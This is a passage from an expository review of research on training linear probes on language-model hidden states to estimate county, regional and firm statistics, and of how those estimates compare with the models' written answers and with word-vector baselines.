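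Li and colleagues compared four methods on 41 tasks, which ranged from air quality and energy use to crime and home values. They used the feature method, trained predictors on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, asked the model directly, and always guessed the average of the known values. For Llama, they describe the first two methods as tied. Hidden states had the lower error on 23 tasks and the feature method on 18, but on six tasks neither did better than guessing the average.

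Llama's direct answers did much worse. They were too off-topic to score on 12 tasks, and they beat the average on only two of the remaining 29. But this comparison is harsh, because the average is calculated from true figures that the model was not given. A model that doubled every city's figure would rank the cities perfectly and still score worse than the average.

The tie suggests that when a probe beats a model's direct answer, the reason may only be that the direct question was a poor one, not that the model contains information it cannot express. Here, the model's answers to different questions gave about as much useful information as the probe once researchers used some known values to combine them.

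The result also suggests that probes may infer economic figures rather than read stored ones. The feature method can estimate taxi traffic even if the model contains no taxi figures, because the predictor infers them from the kind of neighbourhood. Similarly, a probe might estimate a county's unemployment from hidden information about its industries and income, even if the model had never stored an unemployment rate for that county.

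The tie is limited evidence for two reasons. Li and colleagues used only the last layer and compressed it to 32 numbers per city, whereas Buckmann and colleagues got their best results with all 4,096 numbers from an earlier layer, so a better probe might have won. Li and colleagues also tried several predictors for each method, including decision trees, and reported the best result, so they did not test linear probes specifically.

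Direct questions are sometimes more accurate than indirect ones. GPT-4o's direct answers about average home values in 200 US cities had an error of about 24, compared with 184 for the feature method. When a model has learned the figure itself, using scores from 0 to 10 loses precision.

*CityLens* (2025) found the same general pattern when it asked models that take both images and text to estimate socioeconomic indicators for urban areas. The models' direct estimates often stayed close to the city average, and regression on features from the models did significantly better.

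### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

When a model lacks a figure, it often answers with one of a few round numbers. Li and colleagues asked for the mining output of 245 Chinese cities and got "50" for 176 of them and "5" for another 54. Even when a model writes the same answer for two cities, it may assign different probabilities to the possible answers, and a researcher can use these probabilities directly.

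Suppose a model rates unemployment in two counties on a scale from 0 to 9, so that each rating takes a single token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Rating | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Most probable rating** | **3** | **3** |
| **Expected rating** | **3.6** | **2.8** |

Under greedy decoding, the model writes "3" for both counties. If it draws one rating at random for each county, it ranks A above B 61% of the time, gives them the same rating 34% of the time and ranks B above A 5% of the time. The expected rating, which is the sum of each possible rating times its probability, is 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.6 for A and 2.8 for B. The expected rating has no sampling noise, so it always ranks A first.

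*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* compared written ratings with expected ratings for six indicators with known values. For both models that allowed the comparison, the expected ratings had a higher Spearman correlation with the known values on every indicator. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.84 for population density but only from 0.83 to 0.85 for infant mortality. The largest gain was for GPT-3.5 Turbo on average temperature, from 0.70 to 0.89. Part of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties between places with the same written rating. This is legitimate because the information that breaks the ties is in the model's output.

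Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025), in *Out of the (Black)Box*, argue for using these probabilities in economics generally, because they are less noisy than a written answer, which mixes the model's estimate with the effects of the procedure that picks tokens. Their main experiment concerns classification, not statistics. GPT-4 labelled 10,000 news items about firms as positive or negative, and the researchers compared each label with the firm's stock return on the same day. The labels matched the direction of the return for about 72.5% of the tenth of items whose probabilities were furthest from 50–50, but for fewer than half of the least certain items.

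A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the probabilities. When asked how confident it was, GPT-4 answered exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 for 85% of its predictions, and these numbers were only mildly related to the probabilities. They also changed a great deal when Chen and colleagues reversed the scale.

Averaging many sampled answers approaches the same expected value and also works for figures that take several tokens. Crane and colleagues had good reason to average, because their GDP estimates for the same quarter had a standard deviation of 0.79 points between runs. This fell only to 0.76 when they set the model to favour the most probable token as strongly as possible.

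The Bank of England study compares its probes with written figures, so its results do not show how much expected values or averages like these would narrow the gap between the two.

### How much data the answers are worth

Correlations and errors don't indicate whether a model's answers are useful compared with collecting data. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure that does, the **equivalent sample size**. It is the number of real observations that a conventional method needs in order to predict as well as the model:

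N* = the smallest N for which error(method trained on N observations) ≤ error(language model)

If a regression needs data on 600 households to match the model, the model's answers are worth 600 households for that task.

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. They described each respondent briefly to GPT-4, for example as a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee who works in engineering and has one child, and asked whether this person owns or rents a home. They also asked about hourly wages, drinking and smoking. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023 and the survey data came out in October 2024, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the responses.

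For comparison, they trained two conventional methods on samples of increasing size: a regression with a penalty on large weights, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The sample sizes in the table are lower bounds at 95% confidence.

| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, regression | Equivalent sample size, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
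| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | 12.50 (root mean squared error) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on smoking and home ownership, but its answers were worth hundreds of observations for home ownership and possibly no more than one for smoking. This is probably because most respondents don't smoke, so predicting "no" for everyone is already hard to beat. The lower bound of 1 means that the data provide no evidence that the model's answers about smoking are valuable, though they may be.

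The equivalent sample size depends on the model, the prompt and the conventional method. If that method is too simple to capture the pattern, it may never match the model, however much data it has, and the equivalent sample size is then infinite. The survey covers individuals, so the results do not carry over directly to counties or firms.

The same reasoning would make comparisons with probes fairer. A researcher who trains a probe on 25 counties should compare its estimates with the model's written answers and also with estimates from an ordinary regression fitted to public data on the same 25 counties.

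## Economic statistics estimated from hidden states

The Bank of England study compares written answers with probe estimates for almost fifty statistics. Buckmann and colleagues published it on 31 October 2025 as Staff Working Paper No. 1,150, in a series for research in progress, and revised it that December. They found that a linear probe usually ranks places and firms more accurately than the model's text output does. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the language model and how much from the true figures the researchers used to train the probe.

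### Data and method

The largest dataset covers 3,142 US counties in 2019. Its nine statistics range from population to the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. Three other datasets, also for 2019, cover 374 districts in the UK, 401 districts in Germany, and 244 larger and 1,165 smaller regions in the EU. The fifth dataset contains nine financial figures, such as total assets, for 1,986 listed US firms at the end of 2022.

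For each statistic, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B-Instruct one unfinished sentence per place or firm. They let the model complete the sentence and extracted a number from what it wrote. They also saved the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 25 and trained a ridge regression to predict the published figure from that hidden state. They trained the regression on four fifths of the cases and used it to estimate the remaining fifth, repeating this with each fifth held out in turn. For US counties, they kept all counties from the same state in the same fifth.

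This split does not remove all regional information. If the hidden states for counties in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi share something, a probe trained on Alabama and Louisiana can estimate the general level of a statistic in Mississippi even if it cannot tell Mississippi's counties apart. The researchers also compared the two methods within individual states with at least 50 counties. This comparison omits mortgage delinquency, one of the statistics on which the probe does much better overall, because no state had 50 counties with published rates.

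Los Angeles County has about ten million people and many counties have fewer than ten thousand, so a regression on raw population figures would mostly fit the largest counties. The researchers therefore took logarithms of population, GDP per capita and similar statistics before training. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also uses logarithms when it trains ridge regressions to recover the size of a number from the hidden state of its last token. Taking logarithms changes what the probe learns but does not directly raise its score, because Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the estimates.

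### Common and uncommon statistics

The table gives the Spearman correlation with the published figures for a selection of the statistics.

| Dataset | Statistic | Probe | Text output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | Population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| US counties | Unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| US counties | GDP per capita | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| US counties | Mortgages 90 or more days overdue | 0.71 | 0.41 |
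| US counties | Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| US firms | Total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| US firms | Price-to-book ratio | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| US firms | Cost-to-revenue ratio | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| UK districts | Average house price | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| German districts | Unemployment rate | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| German districts | Government employees per 1,000 people | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Larger EU regions | Unemployment rate | 0.81 | 0.88 |
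| Larger EU regions | Burglaries per 100,000 people | 0.62 | −0.43 |

Llama's written answers are as good as the probe's estimates, or slightly better, for the population and unemployment of US counties, which encyclopedias and local newspapers often report. The probe does far better on overdue mortgages and the number of businesses per 100,000 people, which few texts report by county. Buckmann and colleagues conclude that the probe's advantage is largest for less common statistics.

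The pattern has exceptions. Firms publish their total assets every year, yet the probe's correlation for this statistic is still 0.12 higher than the text output's. The text output does better on the price-to-book ratio, which compares a firm's market value with the accounting value of its equity, though neither method does well. The probe is also weak on some uncommon statistics. For investment per employee in German districts, its correlation is only 0.17, compared with −0.05 for the text output.

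The probe beats the written answers by an average of 16 points for both the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models. A few statistics on which the written answers are nearly useless raise this average. The lead is about 65 points for businesses per 100,000 people and the cost-to-revenue ratio, and between 5 and 30 points for most of the other US statistics. In the German data, the probe scores higher on all 12 statistics for which the written answers have a score, including familiar ones such as unemployment, perhaps because far fewer texts give figures for a German district than for an American county.

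### Repeated answers

In its written answers, the model often gave many counties the same number. Buckmann and colleagues found this by counting the distinct values in each state, in both the published data and the model's answers. Such answers can be sensible individually and still get a low score. The figures below are invented.

| County | True share of overdue mortgages (%) | Text output | Probe |
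|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| E | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| F | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | **0.65** | **0.89** |

Six counties make 15 pairs. The text output puts five pairs in the right order and ties the other ten. The probe scores higher, with 13 pairs in the right order, although it reverses the other two, A with B and D with E.

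A regression on 4,096 numbers almost never gives two counties exactly the same estimate, so part of its lead over the written answers may come from breaking ties. The probabilities behind those answers could also break ties.

Larger and newer models also give answers that vary too little. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, had GPT-4o generate tables of 100 cities each. Even when the prompt contained guidance on realistic variation, the largest city economy in a table was only about 325 times the smallest, compared with about 20,700 times in samples of 100 real Chinese cities. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared survey answers about life satisfaction with predictions from six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The predictions varied much less than people's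 answers, although differences in spread between income groups were largely realistic. Neither paper tested recall of county statistics, but both suggest that bunching isn't limited to a small model from 2024.

### Other prompts, other models and longer reasoning

Buckmann and colleagues tried four prompts, and the unfinished sentence had the highest response rate and, on average, the most accurate answers. The other three were a direct question, a question preceded by five examples with their true answers, and a question with an instruction to think carefully before answering. For firms' price-earnings ratios, the unfinished sentence got a usable number every time, compared with 91% of the time for the direct question and 88% for the instruction to think carefully. The main comparison therefore uses text output from the best of these prompts, although other methods might get better answers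 from the model.

The result also held for other open models with between one billion and 70 billion weights. For this comparison, the researchers trained the probes on each model's last layer, since the models have different numbers of layers. Llama's probes did best without compression, but probes for Microsoft's Phi models usually did better when the researchers first compressed the hidden states with principal component analysis. This method replaces thousands of overlapping numbers with the few combinations that account for most of the variation, and the researchers used 25 combinations for Phi.

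A model that writes only a number cannot work out the answer first. The researchers therefore tested QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, against Qwen 2.5 32B, the model it was built from. To limit computation, they used 500 places or firms per statistic. The median answer from QwQ-32B took 1,767 tokens, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. The extra reasoning helped a lot on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 did worst, but did not consistently help on the rest. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 beat the text output of both models on most statistics.

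One of the reasoning traces concerns overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey. The model recalled a national delinquency rate of 3–4%, considered whether damage from Hurricane Sandy in 2012 could still affect the 2019 rate, later put the national average at about 1.8%, and guessed that a county with economic problems would be somewhat above the state average. Most of these considerations are relevant, but the model has no information about how much each should change the estimate, and its starting point is uncertain. Ridge regression gets this kind of information from the counties with known rates.

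QwQ-32B dates from March 2025, so its results are weak evidence about later reasoning models. But for this model, more than 200 times as much text was not enough to match a linear probe.

### What the labels contribute

In the main test, the researchers trained each probe on the true figures for about 80% of the places, which is roughly 2,500 labels for a county statistic with complete data. The language model gets none of these labels when it writes its answer. An obvious objection is that the probe's success may partly reflect what it learned from them.

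Spearman correlation measures only how well the order of the estimates matches the order of the true values, which removes one advantage of having labels. A probe trained on real unemployment rates will give estimates at a realistic level, perhaps between 2% and 10%, but this doesn't improve its score. The labels can still improve the order, because the probe can learn from them which characteristics of a place go with high values.

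In the larger EU regions, the text output has a correlation of −0.43 with recorded burglaries. The answers are clearly related to burglary rates, but regions with more recorded burglaries tend to get lower estimates. This is possibly because the model gives higher estimates for poorer regions, whereas police in richer countries often record more burglaries. A researcher who had the recorded rates for some regions would notice this and reverse the ranking, which would change the correlation to 0.43. The probe's correlation is 0.62, so its lead over the text output would shrink from 1.05 to 0.19.

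On this explanation, the hidden states might represent how rich each region is, while the labels show that recorded burglaries rise with income. The model would then contain information about the regions that someone with data on burglaries could use to estimate the burglary figures, so it would be misleading to say that the model knew the figures but failed to state them.

The best reply to the objection is that the probe needs few labels. Buckmann and colleagues trained probes on 25, 50 and 100 cases. With 25, the probe outperformed the text output by 5 points on average, and with 50 it did better on nearly all the statistics. A regression with 4,096 weights cannot learn a complicated relationship from 25 counties, so the probe can only succeed if something closely related to the statistic already accounts for a good part of the variation in the hidden states.

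However, 25 cases are enough to learn that one simple quantity rises or falls with another, which is all the burglary explanation requires. Comparing the two averages also suggests that about 11 of the 16 points depend on having more than 25 labels. So the learning curve is good evidence that the hidden states are informative, but weaker evidence that they contain the specific statistic.

The researchers also gave the language model five labelled examples in its prompt, and it still did worse than the probe, but this test is not very demanding. The smallest probe received 25 examples, which would easily fit in a prompt. For overdue mortgages, the prompt with examples produced a usable number for only 20% of counties, so the model often failed at the format before its knowledge could be tested. Models may also make poor use of examples in a prompt. *GeoReg* (2025) estimates regional statistics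 from only three or five known regions. It has a language model select and organise information from several data sources, then fits a linear regression whose weights it constrains in advance. This works better than putting the same examples in a prompt, so a probe can beat a prompt with examples simply because regression is a better way of learning from them.

The fairest comparisons between hidden states and stated answers use the same labels and the same learning method for both. Li and colleagues did this when they trained predictors on Llama's hidden states and on scores that Llama stated for relevant features of each city, and the two methods roughly tied. Feature scores stated by GPT-4o, a much stronger model whose hidden states are not public, gave a lower error than Llama's hidden states on 38 of the 41 tasks, with one tie. An economist who only wants good estimates may therefore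 do better by fitting a regression to a strong closed model's answers than by probing a small open model, although a probe that used more of Llama's hidden state might narrow the gap.

Buckmann and colleagues could run a similar test with their existing data, which include Llama's written answers for all nine county statistics. A regression trained on the same counties as the probe to predict overdue mortgages from those nine answers would show how much the hidden states add to what the model can state about each county.

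### Estimates without labels for the statistic

The researchers responded to the objection by looking for a method that needs no true values of the statistic being estimated. Suppose they want to estimate mortgage delinquency and have true county figures only for the other eight statistics. If the model represents every statistic in the same internal format, a probe that can read income and unemployment from prompts about them should also be able to read mortgage delinquency from prompts about mortgages.

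They rescaled each statistic to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then trained a small neural network with two layers, of 128 and 32 units, on all but one of the statistics. To keep the network from memorising the training data, they went through the data only 20 times and switched off a random half of the first layer's units at each step. They then applied the network to the statistic they had left out.

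The network beat the text output in some cases but lost to it in most, and a linear model did no better. Probes trained on the same statistic from another part of the world also failed. Those trained on unemployment in the UK and the EU, for example, were on average worse than the text output when applied to the US, and sometimes much worse.

These failures suggest that ordinary probes need labels to locate each statistic in the hidden state, as well as to calibrate the figure found there. If the hidden state before the answer encoded the number in much the same way for every statistic, training on eight statistics should have been enough to find that shared format. The result doesn't rule one out, though, because the network may have been too small or the statistics too few.

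A modified version worked. Buckmann and colleagues kept the true values for the other statistics and added the model's written answers for the missing one, treating them as true. The network trained on this mixture beat the text output for almost every statistic, even when the text output was already accurate, and its average lead was 7.2 points. Changing the network's settings made little difference, and a linear model did only slightly worse. The researchers consider this finding important because it lets them improve on the model's answers for a statistic without any true values for it.

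It may seem odd that training on imperfect answers yields better ones. To see why it can, split each answer into parts:

written answer = true value + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same for similar places, while the individual error varies unpredictably between them. If four counties have nearly identical hidden states and a true rate of 4%, and the model writes 3%, 3%, 5% and 5%, a network trained on those answers will estimate about 4% for all four. The hidden states are too similar for it to fit each answer separately, so the individual errors cancel. If the model had written 3% for all four, the network would have learned 3%. Training on written answers can therefore reduce individual errors but can't by itself correct an error shared by a whole type of county.

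The network could also have learned to reproduce the written answers, including their individual errors. Multiple-choice experiments by Park and colleagues show that this is a real possibility. Probes trained to predict which option a model would choose were often more than 90% accurate, and more accurate than probes trained to predict the right option. Hidden states thus contain some information about the truth as well as the answer the model is about to give, and the training labels largely determine which one a probe finds. In the Bank of England experiment, the short training and the switched-off units probably kept the network from copying individual errors. The true values for the other statistics may also have steered it towards the truth.

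The gain of 7.2 points therefore has at least two possible sources besides knowledge that the model failed to state. First, the network pools thousands of written answers, and the answer for one county contains some information about similar counties. That information is in the model's text output as a whole, though not in any single answer, and the hidden states help show which counties are similar. Second, the network learned from the true values of related statistics. Income and overdue mortgages are probably related, so a network that learned to recognise rich counties from true incomes can use that to estimate overdue mortgages.

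Both explanations are easy to test. The researchers could test for pooling by averaging each county's written answer with those of counties that resemble it in published data, without using hidden states. They could test the role of the other labels by training the network on written answers alone. If the gain remained in the second test and was larger than the gain from averaging, it would be much better evidence that the hidden states contain information about the statistic that the written answers lack.

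### Filling gaps in a dataset

Economic datasets often have missing values, which standard methods estimate from the values that are present. For example, they can estimate a county's missing income from its population, rent and unemployment rate. Buckmann and colleagues tested whether hidden states improve such estimates.

The researchers removed 10%, 25% or 50% of the values from one, two or five columns of a table, and repeated each combination 25 times with different random gaps. They then used three standard methods to estimate the missing values, first from the table alone and then from the table plus 25 numbers for each place or firm that summarised a hidden state. The prompts that produced these hidden states gave only a name and a year, so the hidden states were not specific to any statistic. Adding the numbers generally made the estimates more accurate across the five datasets.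 For US counties, the average error fell by 14%.

The objection about labels has less force here, because both versions of each method use the same known values. Only the hidden states differ, so they must contain information about counties that the other columns of the table do not. The baseline is also more realistic than a single written answer, since someone filling gaps in a table would normally use the rest of the table. But the researchers did not test a third version with the model's written answers added to the table. The experiment shows that a language model's hidden states are a useful source of data on counties, but not that they are a better source than what the model writes.

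### From states to counties

Statistical agencies often publish a figure for large regions but not for the smaller areas within them. The researchers call estimating the figures for these smaller areas super-resolution, a term from image processing. They trained a ridge regression on prompts about the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, using the true state-level figures, and then applied it to prompts about the 3,142 counties. They did the same for the EU, going from 244 regions to 1,165, and for Germany, from 38 to 401.

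There were two baselines. One used the text output for each county, and the other gave every county its state's figure, so all counties in Alabama had Alabama's unemployment rate. The probe beat the text output on most statistics. Using the larger region's figure did worse than both the probe and the text output on the US data, but it worked well for many statistics in Germany, which suggests that neighbouring districts there have much in common.

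On US data, the probe estimated county statistics more accurately than using the state figure for each county. A method that only recognised which state a county belonged to could hardly do this, so the probe must have distinguished between counties within states, although its training data contained no counties. It did need true state-level figures for each statistic, but these are usually easy to find.

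Population was an exception. With Llama, the probe trained on states ranked counties worse than random guessing would have. Llama's hidden states do contain the information, since a probe trained on counties reaches 0.87 for population. The problem must be the relationship that the regression learned from the 51 states, which somehow reversed when the researchers applied it to counties. The same procedure worked with Microsoft's Phi models and beat the state figures, so the task is not impossible for population.

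A statistical agency would find the method most useful where no county figures exist, but there it could not check whether the learned relationship has reversed. Buckmann and colleagues could detect the problem only because they tested the method on statistics that are available at both levels. An agency could at least compare several models and distrust any statistic on which their estimates disagree.

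### Estimates for places worldwide

In *Large Language Models as a New Modality for Generalizable Earth Data Monitoring*, Nie, He and Ma (2025) trained linear regressions on hidden states to estimate 25 indicators across the globe, from temperature to poverty rates. Their method was more accurate than leading methods based on satellite images, needed fewer labelled places to reach a given accuracy, and had less geographic bias. Satellite images are a natural comparison because they are available almost everywhere, but the roofs and roads they show are only indirect signs of income.

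The procedure starts with a pair of coordinates and, like *GeoLLM*, adds an address and a list of nearby places from a map database. In an example from Nie and colleagues, the address is in the Dadukou District of Chongqing, China, and the nearby places include a town, a village, a restaurant and a depot. The language model then processes this description. In an earlier version of the method, presented in *Geolocation Representation from Large Language Models are Generic Enhancers for Spatio-Temporal Learning*, He, Nie and Ma (2024) average the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens in the description and use the result as the input to a linear regression. The description never mentions the indicator being estimated, so the same hidden states can be used for every indicator.

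Both the satellite methods and the hidden-state method learn from labelled places, so comparing them is fairer in this respect than comparing the hidden-state method with unaided text answers. But the researchers did not ask the language model to state the indicators, so the result does not show whether there is a gap between what models contain and what they write. The prompt also contains outside information. A regression may learn a lot from the country and province names, and the density of restaurants and depots around a point indicates how urban it is.

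He and colleagues also used many more labels. For most of the global indicators in the 2024 version, they trained on 80,000 locations and tested on 20,000. If the training locations are spread evenly over the Earth's land, a test location typically has one within a few dozen kilometres, and the two descriptions may name the same province and some of the same nearby places. A regression could then do well by matching place names, even if the language model had learned little about either location's economy. Keeping whole regions out of the training data, as Buckmann and colleagues did with US states, would reduce this risk. Replacing the language model with fixed word vectors would show how much the names alone contribute to the accuracy.

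### Newer models and unpublished data

Buckmann and colleagues did not test the largest open models of the time, such as Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights), and they used only public data. They name both as gaps for later research. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have repeated their comparison on either the largest open models or unpublished data.

Zhang and colleagues come closest on model size. They probed Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles images as well as text. At 72 billion weights, it is about the size of the largest model in the Bank of England study. They could distinguish some relationships between urban quantities in its hidden states, which is a different task from estimating a figure for a named city.

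It is hard to predict how the gap between probe and text would change in stronger models. On average home values in US cities, GPT-4o's direct answers were far more accurate than anything Li and colleagues got from Llama by any method. As models learn to state more figures correctly, their text output may match the probe on more statistics. However, the probe's average lead was the same for Llama 3 70B and the 8B model, even though the 70B model states more facts correctly, so the hidden states evidently improved along with the answers.

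County unemployment rates for 2019 and most of the study's other figures are on public websites, so Llama may have processed many of them in training. A probe that estimates such a figure may be recovering a number the model partly memorized or inferring it from what the model has learned about the county. If a central bank ran the same test on confidential data, such as loan losses that firms report only to their supervisor, memorization of the figures could not explain a success. The probe would have to rely on other characteristics of the firms and learn from its labels how those characteristics relate to loan losses.

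## How much word statistics alone can produce

The name "Orange County, California" itself contains economic information. "California" probably appears near words about technology and expensive housing more often than "Mississippi" does. A probe trained on counties with known rates of overdue mortgages could learn which of these associations go with high rates, and then predict the rates of other counties fairly well. It could do this even if the model had stored only which words occur together, so a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model has computed anything beyond that.

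### Probes that learn random labels

Early doubts about probes concerned a cruder problem, memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for it. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a **control task** by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" happened to get the label for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

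selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

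*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe that only memorises is ideal for the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the language model's weights were also random. How well a probe memorises therefore depends on how easily it can recognise words in the hidden states, as well as on how powerful it is.

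Memorisation is a minor concern in the Bank of England study. With whole states held out, a probe trained on random unemployment rates could not predict the random rates of the test counties. A more useful control would keep the regional pattern and remove everything else.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar for probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could score well just by inferring the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUC was on average 0.284 higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For counties, researchers could shuffle the unemployment rates within each state. A probe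 that did just as well on the shuffled rates would be estimating only each state's general level.

### Information that a model does not need

A probe can also find information the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present tense in the models' representations of other sentences. For the simplest model, which adds up a sentence's word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on mixed tenses.

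Much of this accuracy came from the models' starting word vectors, which other researchers had computed from other text. When the simplest model started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 84% to 60% (guessing gives 50%).

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, a model that predicts words from the text around them, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. Removing detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy,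 compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94%.

In that experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by up to 1.5 points. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property worsened BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries still shows that a property can be easy to decode and matter very little to the predictions.

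Neither study shows that language models leave economic information unused. Testing that requires changing the hidden states. But the result on tense suggests a baseline that anyone can run by training the same probe on the word vectors alone.

### Locations and dates in Llama-2

In one of the best-known claims based on probes, Gurnee and Tegmark argued that language models learn a coherent representation of the real world, not only a huge collection of superficial statistics. Their data included 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through the Llama-2 models and trained ridge regressions on the hidden state of its last token to predict the place's coordinates or the person's year of death. For the largest model, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. They inferred that such models possess "basic ingredients of a world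 model".

They had evidence besides the probe's accuracy. When they left a country out of the probe's training data, the probe tended to place it in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents location and that the probe only learns to convert it into latitude and longitude. They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. They fixed the activity of one date neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values on prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", and this changed which decade the model predicted.

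Gurnee and Tegmark knew that others had predicted locations from word vectors, but objected that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not test word vectors on their own, much larger dataset.

### The same probes on fixed word vectors

Barenholtz used three published sets of static word embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, which represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so "Caspian Sea" became the average of "Caspian" and "Sea". He then trained ridge regressions on these averages, using the places and historical figures released by Gurnee and Tegmark and the same split into training and test sets. The table shows R² on held-out names, with the Llama-2 results from the original study.

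| Input to the probe | Location of places | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Word associations alone thus account for about half the variation in both properties. To see how, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are closer to those of place names in one part of the world than in another. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while names of western places were closer to American universities and cities. Many of these words correlate with longitude, although none specifies one, and a probe can add up thousands of such weak clues.

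Llama-2 still does much better, and most of the improvement must come from what its layers do with the name. The size of its hidden states explains little of the gap, since compressing them from 4,096 numbers to 300 lowered R² only slightly. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to a name's tokens before the first layer, he got an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for the static embeddings.

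### The right country and the right place within it

A probe can score well without distinguishing between counties in the same state. Suppose three counties in one state have unemployment rates of 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.8%, and three in another have 6.0%, 6.5% and 7.0%. A probe that predicts the state average for every county gets a Spearman correlation of 0.88.

Barenholtz measured how much room there is for this with

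η² = variance between groups / total variance

For places grouped by country, η² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a method that used only each place's country could beat Llama-2. For figures grouped by century of death, η² is 0.996. To measure ordering within groups, he subtracted each group's average from the true values and the estimates, then correlated the remainders. Within countries, Llama-2-7B reached 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. Within centuries, Llama-2-7B reached only 0.12 and GloVe 0.05. He concludes that Llama-2's advantage lies mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which better word associations might also achieve.

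The conclusion is right about R², but differences within countries barely affect R². If 96% of the variation is between countries, a perfect ordering within them can add at most 0.04. Fitting those differences also does little to reduce the training error of a probe trained on the whole world, so the probe may miss information that is there.

Another of Barenholtz's own experiments suggests that Llama-2 contains a fair amount of information about where places lie within their countries, and that GloVe's averaged word vectors account for only a small part of it. He removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country, and trained a new probe on what remained. Within countries, the new probe's correlation was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, much higher than the original probe's. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict,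 these figures fell only to 0.46 and 0.39.

Probes of Llama-2 and of word vectors both generalize poorly to regions and periods left out of their training data. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, both did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average location. With whole periods of history left out, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19, which is poor but better than the negative values for the word vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark's better results came from leaving out single countries, whose neighbours were still in the training data.

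### Vectors for one particular place

Averaging word vectors is a weak method because it can't distinguish places that share a name. Gurnee and Tegmark counted 31 U.S. counties called Washington. Llama-2 has the same problem when it receives only a name, but its layers can combine the words in the name into a representation of one place.

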